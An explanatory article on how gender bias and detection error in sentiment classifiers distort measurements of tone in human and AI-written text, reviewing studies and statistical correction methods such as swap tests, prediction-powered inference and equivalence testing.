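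A few hundred labels can noticeably change a model's output. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of a model on 200 captions about men and another on 200 captions about women. The two copies then assigned markedly different emotions to the same 1,000 captions with all gender information removed. The paper suggests that the small samples may have contained different mixtures of emotions. If so, the same problem could easily occur when someone fine-tunes a sentiment classifier on a small set.

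Pretraining can associate gendered words with sentiment before anyone supplies a sentiment label. A BERT-style network learns to predict missing words, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar internal numbers. If "she" appears near "lovely" more often than "he" does, its numbers will partly resemble those of "lovely". Fine-tuning then trains the classifier to use whatever in those numbers separates praise from complaint, so the resemblance affects how it scores every review containing "she".

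*Rewriting History* (2025) provides direct evidence from changing the pretraining text. The researchers swapped the pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions and continued training models on them. The models' accuracy then differed less between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it. However, the test covered occupations rather than sentiment.

Jentzsch and Turan trained classifiers on reviews with gendered words removed, so no labelled review connected "she" with praise or complaint. The differences remained, and they conclude that these come mostly from the pretrained models. The labels may still have had an indirect influence, because the reviews kept actors' names and words such as "pregnant", which a pretrained network connects with "she".

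In the five-language test described earlier, the BERT models had smaller gender differences than the word-based classifiers, although both had learned from the same reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had thought this possible, because a small labelled set contains many accidental associations and a pretrained network should depend on them less. So a pretrained model may be less biased than a classifier trained only on the labelled reviews, even if it has picked up other associations in pretraining.

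When a classifier uses a word list, we can work out the cause of a difference from its scores. SentimentR's scores for the earthquake sentences are consistent with adding the valences of the listed words and dividing by the square root of the number of words. If "earthquake" has a valence of −0.5 and "son" is not listed, "My son is in an earthquake" gets −0.5 / √6, or −0.20. The sentence about a daughter gets 0.04, so "daughter" must have a valence of about +0.6, since (0.6 − 0.5) / √6 is 0.04. The same entry would add only 0.12 to the score of a 25-word sentence.

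### Removing gendered words or adding swapped copies

Deleting the gendered words from the training reviews did very little to reduce bias. Compared with training on the original reviews, the mean absolute difference fell in 10 of Jentzsch and Turan's 21 comparisons, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 2. For BERT base, tested with pronouns, the difference rose from 0.0025 to 0.0036.

They also report no considerable effect from adding swapped copies, but the copies appear to have helped. The score gap moved closer to zero in 15 of 21 comparisons. With the longest list, the gap went from −0.0020 to almost exactly zero for RoBERTa base, and from −0.0137 to −0.0034 for ALBERT large. All six results that fell short of high significance came from classifiers trained on swapped copies. Deletion and copying probably differ because deletion leaves the pretrained associations unchanged, whereas training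 on two copies with the same label penalises any use of the gendered word. The doubled training set may also have contributed.

The score gap can shrink without individual reviews getting more consistent scores. For BERT base with the longest list, swapped copies reduced the gap from −0.0035 to −0.0005, but the mean absolute difference only fell from 0.0056 to 0.0055. The gap shrank mainly because positive and negative differences cancelled out more.

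*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) describes a more careful way to make the copies. Crowdworkers rewrote 98,583 passages to change a person's gender, race or age, and the researchers trained a model on these to rewrite other text. They fine-tuned classifiers on rewritten film-review sentences and measured how often the classifiers' labels for test sentences changed when those sentences were rewritten. Fine-tuning on rewritten sentences lowered the share of changed labels from 2.55% to 1.02% for a standard RoBERTa model, with accuracy unchanged at 93.5%, but raised it from 1.02% to 3.06% for a RoBERTa model pretrained on a tenth of the text. The lowest share, 0.51%, came from a model trained on rewritten text in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

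These percentages are all multiples of 0.51, which would be consistent with a test set of 196 sentences. If so, the improvement was a fall from five changed labels to two, and the deterioration was a rise from two to six. The results also combine gender with race and age, so they are weak evidence about gender in either direction.

### What the swapped reviews leave out

Gendered words are harder to swap in natural text than in a template, and a difference in scores may partly reflect damaged prose. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of a simple word swap that leaves a passage about Elizabeth with "he" and "king". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) mentions "he has hot flashes because of menopause". Jentzsch and Turan didn't change names, and their longest list includes "count", which presumably turned "I lost count" into "I lost countess" in some reviews. Longer lists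 generally gave larger differences. Jentzsch and Turan take this to mean that all kinds of gendered words carry bias, but a longer list also breaks more sentences.

Asyrofi and colleagues used software that finds every mention of a person and changes the name and pronouns together. Two native speakers rated samples of the results 2.61 out of 3 for fluency on average, compared with 2.03 for an earlier tool. However, the method discards any text in which the software can't identify the person reliably, which reduces its coverage.

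Making everyone in a review female in one version and male in the other turns a film about a married couple into a film about two wives or two husbands, so the test partly compares how the classifier responds to lesbian and gay couples. Swapping one person at a time would avoid this.

As with templates, even a perfect swap doesn't reveal detection error, because the reviewer's style stays the same.

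## Accuracy on text written by women and by men

To find out whether a classifier misses more sentiment in writing by women or by men, researchers need texts by people of known gender and some record of what each writer felt. Online reviews come close to providing both, because many reviewers use their first name and all of them give a star rating.

### Hotel and restaurant reviews

Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in sentiment analysis*, ran a word-list program on TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants by UK residents. It was less accurate on men's reviews than on women's for restaurants and for every type of hotel he tested. Thelwall attributes this to men expressing sentiment less explicitly. According to the University of Wolverhampton's *Sentiment analysis software has female gender bias, research reveals* (2018), women more often used words such as "lovely", "delicious" and "amazing",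 while men used more factual words such as "location", "building" and "beer". A word-list program would detect little sentiment in an invented review such as "Central location, proper beer, booked again for May", although the writer is obviously pleased.

A program that learns from examples might do better, because it could learn that "booked again" goes with high ratings. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, tested this with a support vector machine, a classifier that learned from the reviews which words and short phrases go with which rating. He started with about 3.6 million reviews by UK residents and inferred gender from the first name or username. He kept only names that belong to one gender at least 90% of the time in US census data, which excluded about 70% of the material. He then took at most one review per person and equal numbers at each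 of the five rating levels, so the samples from women and men had the same mix of ratings.

Thelwall trained classifiers on men's reviews, on women's reviews and on an equal mixture, and tested each on new reviews by both. With 4,000 training reviews of three-star hotels, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.775 to 0.78 for women's reviews and 0.745 to 0.76 for men's. At the top of each range, the predictions accounted for about 61% of the variation in women's ratings and 58% in men's (the squares of the correlations). The difference is small, but it also appeared for four-star hotels, for all hotels together and for restaurants, at almost every size of training set.

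Even classifiers trained only on men's reviews predicted women's ratings more accurately than men's, so a shortage of male examples can't explain the gap. Outsiders misreading men's reviews can't explain it either, because the reviewers gave the ratings themselves.

Gender-specific training helped a little when the number of training reviews was fixed. Training only on men's reviews gave the best results for men's reviews in 7 of 14 comparisons, and training only on women's gave the best results for women's in 10 of 14. But training on one gender means discarding the other gender's reviews, and a mixed training set twice the size was more accurate in every case. In the word-list study, Thelwall likewise found no evidence that separate versions for women and men would solve the problem. He suggests measuring accuracy separately for each gender and correcting the results accordingly.

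Both studies cover one country and one website, and Thelwall doesn't claim that classifiers are usually more accurate for one gender. Inferring gender from names also puts some reviewers in the wrong group, which probably makes the measured difference slightly too small.

### Posts labelled by the people who wrote them

*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, the largest study of this question, uses 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 users of TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel. Users state their own gender and tag each post with a mood, such as "lonely" or "excited". The study used 16 of the 64 mood tags, eleven negative and five positive, and checked whether classifiers gave each post the matching sentiment. Most benchmarks for sentiment classifiers instead rely on labels from people other than the writer, which could hide a bias if those people read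 one gender's writing less well.

The researchers had reasons to expect either lower or higher accuracy on women's posts. Machine learning often works less well for women because training data contain less material about them. But studies of emotional expression have found women to be more expressive, which could make their posts easier to classify.

They registered their analysis plan in advance for three tools based on word lists (VADER, the NRC lexicon and LIWC-22) and six fine-tuned models. They later added nine large language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and prompted each to label posts as negative, neutral or positive.

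The study separates two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label on a post with a negative mood tag, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label on a post with a positive or negative tag. Each error rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. For example, if a classifier labels a third of the "sad" posts negative, a third neutral and a third positive, its valence and salience error rates are both 50%, and its total error rate is 67%.

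Men's posts had significantly more valence errors than women's in all 18 combinations of tool and sentiment (positive or negative), 43 of 45 combinations of tool and broader emotion, and 115 of 144 combinations of tool and mood tag. Women's error rate was never significantly higher. The closest case was the NRC lexicon, which marked women's negative posts as neutral somewhat more often than men's, but the difference did not reach the threshold set in advance.

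All nine large language models also made more valence and salience errors on men's posts than on women's. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it was not in their plan, and they tested only one prompt. They ran every model on their own computers to protect users' privacy, so the results don't show how larger commercial models would perform.

The counts somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. All the tools scored the same posts, so anything unusual about men's posts on TalkLife would affect every result. The significance test also treats posts as independent, although the average user wrote about twelve. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the sample includes nearly 150,000 users and the difference is in the same direction in every result.

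To estimate the effect on applications, the researchers calculated how much more of an emotion a classifier would find in women's posts than in men's if both groups expressed it equally often. In a made-up example, a classifier that recognises 70% of women's excited posts and 60% of men's would make women appear to express excitement 17% more often (0.70 / 0.60 ≈ 1.17). They call this percentage the bias attribution factor. It was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, and as high as 50% in some. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which sadness on US social media rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

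The averages across all models were:

| Emotion | Bias attribution factor by mood tag |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, Happy 9.7% |
| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, Caring 13.3%, Loving 7.4% |
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, Sad 8.6% |
| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, Nervous 12.1%, Worried 11.7%, Afraid 9.1%, Stressed 8.5% |
| Anger | Furious 16.6%, Angry 5.3%, Frustrated 4.1%, Annoyed 3.8% |

The factor varies as much within an emotion as between emotions. It is three times as high for "furious" as for "angry", and the study doesn't explain why. The five positive tags average 13.6% and the eleven negative ones 9.8%.

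These percentages compare a group of only women with a group of only men, so the effect on most real comparisons is smaller. With the invented detection rates above, a sample that is 60% women would appear only 3% more excited than one that is 40% women.

### Do men write less explicitly, or is it something else?

A higher error rate for men could come from the mood tags rather than the classifiers. If men choose tags less carefully, a classifier's output will differ from their tags more often, even when it classifies the text correctly.

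Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and communicating feelings. *Gender differences in alexithymia*, by Mendia, Zumeta and colleagues, pooled 120 studies with 88,721 participants, and the TalkLife researchers cite it as evidence that men have more trouble describing their feelings to others. The pattern is less clear in young people. *Do Emotional Components of Alexithymia Mediate the Interplay…*, a study of cyberbullying, found higher alexithymia in girls and describes earlier results for adolescents as contradictory. Alexithymia could make posts vaguer and so harder to classify, or it could lead people to choose tags badly, which would make the classifier look wrong even when it's right. The TalkLife data can't separate these effects.

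In a second dataset, the writers didn't have to label their own mood. It contains 1,001 descriptions of events, each written for an emotion fixed in advance, such as disgust at the news that hunters had killed a famous lion. The TalkLife researchers used it to test how well people recognize the emotion in women's and men's descriptions. Five readers saw each description without the emotion word and chose from seven emotions. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for descriptions by men and 23.6% for those by women. When the readers' majority choice counted as the answer, the error rates were 23.4% for men's descriptions and 18.2% for women's. That difference is only just significant (P = 0.047), but it is in the same direction as the TalkLife results, and careless tagging can't explain it.

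If people miss more emotion in men's writing, the people who label training data probably do too, and classifiers could learn the error from them. Labeling errors may contribute to the accuracy gap but can't fully explain it, since Thelwall's classifiers learned from the reviewers' own ratings and still did worse on men's reviews.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that explicit wording makes emotions easier to recognise. In the study, 123 social media users labelled the emotions in 729 of their own posts, and other people and five large language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers was best when a post contained words such as "happy" or "thank you". It was poor when a post had few such cues, as when one user introduced a pet dove and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. The study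 had too few posts from each demographic group to show whether emotions were easier to recognise in women's posts.

Li and colleagues also gave the language models each writer's age, gender and race. The typical agreement with the writers' labels hardly changed, so giving a model the writer's gender doesn't necessarily make it much better at reading the text. Many writers chose "neutral" for posts that contained visible emotion, which is another reason to be cautious about self-labels.

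Differences in topic are harder to rule out. The TalkLife result holds within individual mood tags, so it can't simply reflect men and women posting about different moods. Thelwall separated restaurants from hotels and three-star from four-star hotels. But neither study controlled for what people discussed within a post or review. Men's reviews may be harder to score because men write more about the building and the beer, in which case women's reviews about the same things would be equally hard to score. The cause makes little difference to a hotel chain, because the program misses men's opinions either way. It matters more for AI text, because a researcher can ask for messages about the same thing to a woman and to a man, and an error that comes only from topic would then largely disappear.

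Star ratings could also mean different things to women and men. Bayerl et al. (2024), in *Gender rating gap in online review*, analyzed 1.2 billion observations from five platforms and found that women give higher ratings on average. If a woman gives four stars to a stay that a man would give three, star ratings are not a fair standard for judging a classifier on both women's and men's reviews.

Two lab experiments by the same team suggest that this is not the main reason for the gap. Dolan (2024) describes them in *Researchers discover surprising gender gap in online reviews on “a gigantic scale”*. More than 1,100 people rated AI-generated paintings in one experiment, and a similar number rated short pieces of music in the other. Women and men privately liked the works about equally, but dissatisfied women were less willing than dissatisfied men to post a review. *Behind-the-Paper*, the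 team's summary, adds that satisfied women and men were about equally likely to post.

Thelwall's samples had equal numbers at each rating, so women's higher average rating can't have caused his result. But if reluctance to post means that women leave one-star reviews only when they are really angry, those reviews may be unusually explicit and therefore easy to classify. The higher accuracy would then partly reflect which women post. This would not explain why TalkLife's positive posts also show a difference.

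Contrary evidence comes from *Investigating gender and racial-ethnic biases in sentiment analysis of language* (Zhou and Srivastava, 2024), which applied common word-list tools to interviews with participants in a team competition that lasted several days. Women's scores were higher on average and varied more, but there was no evidence of predictive bias by gender, meaning a difference in how the scores relate to an outcome. This result and the earlier one could both be right, because an interviewer's questions may draw out opinions that a man would leave implicit in a review. The tools may also have missed more of what the men felt without this affecting how the scores related to the outcome.

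There is fairly strong evidence that classifiers do slightly to moderately worse on men's writing than on women's, at least for English posts and reviews. The most likely reason is that men's wording is less explicit, though no one has shown how much of the difference this explains.

### From human writers to AI text

An AI model can also word its messages more or less explicitly depending on its assigned persona or the person it is addressing. Suppose a chatbot congratulates a woman on her promotion with "I'm so thrilled for you, what wonderful news!" and a man with "Well earned. Drinks on Friday?" A classifier may score the first message strongly positive and the second nearly neutral. If readers find the two equally friendly, the difference in scores is a detection error.

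None of the studies above tested classifiers on AI text, so extending their findings from human writing to AI text is an inference. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) used an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier, trained on film-review sentences, to compare AI-written reference letters for women and men. But it did not test whether the classifier was equally accurate on both sets of letters.

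The problem with implicit sentiment should carry over to AI outputs, whichever gender it affects. If a model writes more plainly to women, a classifier will tend to underrate the messages to women instead. The size of the effect on TalkLife is a poor guide to its size in chatbot replies, which are usually longer than social media posts and are often explicitly friendly, so there is less implicit sentiment for a classifier to miss.

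On TalkLife, a classifier is accurate if its score matches the writer's mood. An AI-written message has no such mood to check against, so the obvious standard is how readers perceive its tone. But readers also missed more emotion in men's descriptions than in women's. If they find "Well earned. Drinks on Friday?" less warm than the message to the woman, a classifier that scores it lower is right about the tone, regardless of what a person writing the same words might have felt.

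A direct test would adapt Thelwall's design. Researchers would have people rate the warmth of AI messages to women and to men, select equal numbers from each group at each level of warmth, and check whether the classifier still scored one group's messages higher. They would also need to remove names and gendered words before scoring to separate detection error from offset error.

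## How a classifier's error enters a score of AI text, and how to remove it

Suppose an AI model writes messages to women and men, and a sentiment classifier scores the messages to women 0.05 higher on average. Offset error, detection error and a real difference in tone could each have contributed to this gap. An equation shows how the three add up and which of them a given correction removes.

### The score gap as a sum

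It is easiest to measure tone from −1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. For a text about or addressed to a person of gender g, the classifier's score is then roughly

S = a(g) + k(g)T + noise

T is the true tone, the rating that careful readers would give the text. The offset a(g) is how much the gendered words add to the score. The factor k(g) is the share of the true tone that the classifier picks up in the style the AI model uses for that gender. With no offset and a k of 0.8, a text with a true tone of 0.5 scores 0.4. The noise covers all other errors and averages out over many texts.

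Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives

score gap = a(F) − a(M) + k(F)T(F) − k(M)T(M)

where T(F) and T(M) are the mean true tones. A perfect classifier has no offset and a k of 1, so its score gap is simply T(F) − T(M). For any other classifier it helps to rearrange the terms:

score gap = [a(F) − a(M)] + k̄[T(F) − T(M)] + [k(F) − k(M)]T̄

k̄ is the average of the two k values, and T̄ is the average of the two mean tones. The first term is the offset error. The second is the real difference, usually somewhat reduced because classifiers miss some of the tone. The third is the detection error, which grows with the average tone, so the same classifier may produce almost no false gap on neutral case notes and a large one on cheerful chatbot replies.

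Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier scores each sentence separately and a female word raises a sentence's score by 0.02 compared with the matching male word. That is 1% of the scale, well within the range that Kiritchenko and Mohammad found in 2018. If 40% of the sentences contain such a word, the false gap is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008.

Now suppose there is no offset, and the messages to women and men have the same true tone of 0.4. The classifier detects 90% of the tone in messages to women and 80% in messages to men. The average scores are 0.36 and 0.32, so the false gap is 0.04, five times as large as the one from the offset.

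A detection error of this size can also hide a real difference. If the AI model is colder to women, with a true tone of 0.38 against 0.42 for men, the scores are 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.342 for women and 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336 for men. The classifier then rates the messages to women as slightly warmer.

A straight line is only an approximation for scores on a continuous scale, because a classifier may respond less to tone near the ends of the scale. For classifiers with two labels it is exact. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive it for LLM judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect, and the same algebra holds for "warm" and "not warm":

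expected share labelled warm = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

θ is the true share of warm texts, q₁ the probability that the classifier recognises a warm text, and q₀ the probability that it recognises one that isn't warm. The slope q₁ + q₀ − 1 corresponds to k, and 1 − q₀ to the offset. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.7, a true share of 75% comes out right, lower shares come out too high and higher ones too low. In this version the offset can differ between women and men even in texts without gendered words, if the classifier raises more false alarms on one style than on the other.

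### Large samples and accurate classifiers

Scoring more texts reduces the noise, but the classifier's systematic error stays the same size. Suppose a researcher scores 2,000 pairs of messages, the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the classifier alone creates a gap of 0.007 (again, invented numbers). Then

t = 0.007 / (0.1 / √2,000) ≈ 3.1

and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 500 studies. With 500 pairs, t would be 1.6 and the researcher would report no significant difference. The AI model treats women and men alike in both cases. A significance test only shows that the gap in scores is unlikely to come from the particular texts in the sample. It doesn't separate the AI model's contribution from the classifier's.

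A highly accurate classifier can still bias a result. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 hand-labelled comments from news sites. It was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. These errors were enough to change the result of an analysis of toxicity, likes and identity. The analysis showed a small negative effect of likes on toxicity with Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect with the human labels.

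A classifier's errors can push a result in any direction when they depend on the group. TeBlunthuis and colleagues explain that random errors in a simple two-variable regression only weaken a real relationship. Many researchers assume this is true of classification errors in general, so that a positive finding is safe. Of 48 studies using automated text classification that the team reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

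### When the error vanishes or cancels

A chatbot reply that addresses the user only as "you" contains no gendered word, so a(F) and a(M) are equal and the offset is zero. For example, "You handled that really well" is the same string whoever receives it. A large share of ordinary chatbot replies are like this, but a first name in the greeting or a "bro" reintroduces the offset. Detection error can remain even without the offset, because it comes from the style of the text.

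The offset can also cancel when a researcher compares two AI models using the same prompts and classifier. If both models use gendered words equally often, the classifier adds the same false gap to each, and subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes it. But if model A has a gendered word in 40% of its sentences and model B in 10%, because B often writes "the client" where A writes "she", an offset of 0.02 adds 0.008 to A's gap and 0.002 to B's, making A appear more biased by 0.006.

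Detection error cancels less easily because it is proportional to the average tone. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of the tone in messages to women and 80% in messages to men, whichever model wrote them. A warm model with an average tone of 0.6 gets a false gap of 0.06, and a reserved one with an average of 0.2 gets 0.02. A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier could therefore triple its measured gender gap without changing how it treats women relative to men.

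The share detected may also differ between the models themselves. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark the answers of two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen, but one judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind. That judge's q₁ + q₀ − 1, which corresponds to k, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The judge was an LLM scoring correctness, not tone, but the result shows that using the same scorer for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

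### Pass/fail thresholds

Some pipelines turn the score into a decision. For example, a company might block or rewrite any reply that scores below 0.30 for warmth. A shift of 0.02 then changes the outcome for every reply it moves across the threshold, and the number of these depends on how closely the scores cluster there. If scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.4, the shift changes the outcome for 0.02 / 0.2 = 10% of replies. If they are spread evenly over the whole scale from −1 to +1, it changes the outcome for 0.02 / 2 = 1%.

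Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, found a similar effect in real comments. They took 4,000 online comments containing "he" or "she", replaced a pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, and scored the results for toxicity. In the Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by just over 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. But of the comments marked toxic in at least one version, 10% to 40% were marked toxic in only one, depending on the threshold. A shift that looks negligible as an average can therefore change many individual labels, though these figures don't measure gender bias, because the names changed more than gender.

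Huang and colleagues avoid depending on one threshold by averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1. At each threshold, they take the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of texts that score above it. The average of these differences is called the Wasserstein distance. If one group's scores match the other's except that each is 0.02 higher, the distance is 0.02, regardless of how the scores cluster.

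This removes the arbitrary choice of threshold, but the classifier's full error still enters the score. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) applied the measure to five language models and five sets of prompts that mention groups such as women and men. The results ranged from 0.000 to 0.137, and 20 of the 25 were below 0.02. An offset like those in the 2018 competition could produce values that small on its own, if it affected whole replies as strongly as short sentences. Bouchard acknowledges that the classifier's biases can carry over into the results and that he has not quantified this.

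### Removing the offset with swapped or neutral words

The first remedy is to run a swap test on each of the AI model's outputs. The average score difference between the female and male versions estimates a(F) − a(M), and subtracting it from the score gap removes the offset error. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest instead replacing each text's score with the average over its versions, so that no separate subtraction is needed.

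The following table combines the two invented examples from above, with an offset of 0.008, detected shares of 90% and 80%, and an equal true tone of 0.4:

| | With female words | With male words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages written to women | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| Messages written to men | 0.328 | 0.320 | 0.324 |

The unadjusted score gap is 0.368 − 0.320 = 0.048. The two versions in each row differ by 0.008, which is the offset. Using the averages reduces the gap to 0.040, all of which is detection error. The swap can't remove this part, because the style stays the same and the classifier still detects 90% of the tone in a message written to a woman.

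Swapping can damage the text, as with the film reviews, and scoring many copies of every output is slow. *BiasRV* (2021) describes a tool that tests a classifier's predictions with swapped copies while the classifier is in use. A two-step shortcut reduced the extra work by 74% but missed 6.7% of the biased predictions.

The second remedy is to score neutralised text. In every output, the researcher replaces gendered words by the same rules, changing "she" and "he" to "they", "wife" and "husband" to "spouse", and names to a label such as "the client", and then scores only the results. Since no gendered words remain, a(F) and a(M) are equal. Bouchard recommends something similar for measures of word overlap between two replies, because "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work" should count as identical.

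Replacing gendered words with a neutral one can introduce a new error. SentimentR scored the earthquake sentence higher with "spouse" than with "wife" or "husband". If an AI model mentions women's husbands more often than men's wives, replacing both words with "spouse" would raise the scores of texts about women more than those of texts about men.

Neutralising can also make prose awkward, and "they" may leave it unclear who did what. This may change a classifier's scores, and the changes only cancel out if the women's and men's texts need about the same number of replacements. It makes sense to try both remedies on a few hundred outputs. If the two corrected gaps differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher should read the texts for which the two remedies give the most different results.

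### Correcting both errors with human ratings

To remove detection error, the researcher needs to know what the classifier missed, and that takes human ratings. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs for women and another of the outputs for men.
2. Neutralise the gendered words so that raters don't react to them, and have several people rate the tone of each text on the classifier's scale.
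3. For each gender, subtract the classifier's average score on the original sample texts from the raters' average.
4. Add the result to the classifier's average for all texts of that gender.

With invented numbers, this might give:

| | Classifier, all texts | Classifier, sample | Raters, sample | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.368 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Men | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

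With a separate correction for each gender, the gap falls from 0.048 to −0.002. If the researcher pooled the samples and added the average correction of 0.055 to both groups, the averages would be closer to the truth, but the gap would still be 0.048.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the program that supplies the scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. Here H is a human rating and λ (lambda) is a weight between 0 and 1:

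corrected average = λ × (average S on the unrated texts) + average of (H − λS) on the rated texts

With λ at 1, this is essentially the four-step procedure. With λ at 0, it uses only the human ratings. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased, because the second term removes any error the first introduces. λ affects only the precision. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with a poor classifier, the original method can give wider intervals than the human ratings alone, and it chooses λ from the data to avoid this.

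The number of ratings limits how small a gap the researcher can measure. Suppose the difference between the raters' score and the classifier's varies across texts with a standard deviation of 0.15, and people rate 200 texts for each gender. If there are enough unrated texts that they add almost no error, the standard error of the corrected gap is about √(2 × 0.15² / 200) = 0.015. The 95% interval around −0.002 then runs from about −0.031 to 0.027. This rules out the original gap of 0.048, but a real gap of 0.02 in either direction remains possible. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 1,730 ratings per gender.

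For yes-or-no labels, Lee and colleagues solve their equation for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share that the classifier labels warm. Suppose it labels 74% of the women's messages and 66% of the men's as warm. In the human-rated samples, it recognises 90% of the women's warm messages, 80% of the men's, and 90% of the messages to either that aren't warm. The corrected shares are 0.64 / 0.8 and 0.56 / 0.7, which are both 80%. In one of their examples, about 200 rated texts are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is the interval for one group's share, so a comparison of two groups needs more.

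Lee and colleagues also show that one set of ratings can be reused on new data with a different mix of right and wrong answers, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. In an audit for gender bias, these values may differ between women's and men's texts, and using one group's values for the other assumes that they don't. In Fiedler's biology test, one shared correction moved the first judge's estimate from 12.7 to 33 points in the wrong direction, because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1 and so enlarges any existing gap. With a separate *PPI++* correction for each model, the estimate had the right sign but was three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting q₁ + q₀ − 1 for each model and the difference between the two, and making weaker claims if the scorer is poor or the difference is large. A tone audit should do the same for women's and men's texts.

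TeBlunthuis and colleagues used simulations to compare four methods for correcting a regression for classifier error. Only their own method, which models the classifier's errors explicitly, worked when the classifier supplied the outcome and its errors depended on another variable in the analysis. Tone audits have this structure, with tone as the outcome and gender as the other variable. For LLM judges, *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proves a tighter limit on the bias for a group when the correction procedure uses information about which texts belong to that group.

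### Putting a bound on the error

Before relying on a classifier, a researcher can run a swap test on it, as Rickman did with care records. Researchers often report that the classifier showed no significant gender difference, but this is weak evidence, because a test with few texts can miss even a large error. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) argues more generally that finding no bias in a sample doesn't show that there is none in the population. In a large sample, on the other hand, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

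*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, for auditing insurance prices. The auditor first decides how large a difference is acceptable and then calculates a confidence interval for the actual difference. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the acceptable range and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the result is "insufficient information", and the auditor collects more data.

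Here is how this would work for the offset, with a tolerance of ±0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1 and invented results:

| Pairs | Measured offset | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.011 to 0.021 | No | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.003 to 0.011 | Yes | Insufficient information |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.005 to 0.009 | Yes | Pass |
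| 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.016 to 0.024 | Yes | Fail |

A conventional report would clear the classifier in the first row, although its offset could be twice the tolerance, and flag the one in the third row, although its offset is almost certainly acceptable. Under Huang and Hooker's sample-size formula, an auditor needs about 1,260 pairs for an 80% chance of passing a classifier whose true offset is 0.003, and about 6,870 pairs if the true offset is 0.007, which is closer to the limit.

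The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, based on the size of the gap they want to measure. A tolerance of 0.01 is small enough for detecting a difference of 0.1 between women and men, but not one of 0.01. The calculation also assumes that pairs are independent. If the AI model wrote twenty replies to each prompt, the auditor should resample whole prompts when estimating the interval, since replies to the same prompt resemble each other. A pass applies only to the kind of text tested. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a clean result can give a false sense of security, because such tests can't exclude biases they don't cover. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) offers a way to calculate bounds for many subgroups, which an auditor could use to check complaints, condolences and congratulations separately.

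Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, start from the opposite assumption and certify a violation only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the tolerance. They also describe a more sensitive test for early warnings, which accepts more false alarms to miss fewer problems. The right choice depends on the claim. Anyone who says that a classifier is good enough to measure gender differences should have to show that its error is small, while a public accusation of bias against an AI developer should require evidence that the gap is too large for the classifier's error to explain.

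Detection error is harder to bound than the offset, because the auditor has to compare different texts instead of two versions of the same one. The auditor can plot classifier scores against human ratings for each gender and fit a line to each plot. The slopes estimate k(F) and k(M), but careless ratings will make both estimates too small, so each text needs several raters. The auditor can also compare the classifier's accuracy for each gender. Ethayarajh calculates that it takes 11,903 labelled examples to establish a difference of five percentage points with 95% confidence, but that assumes the greatest possible variance. For a classifier that is right about 80% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives about 490 texts per gender.

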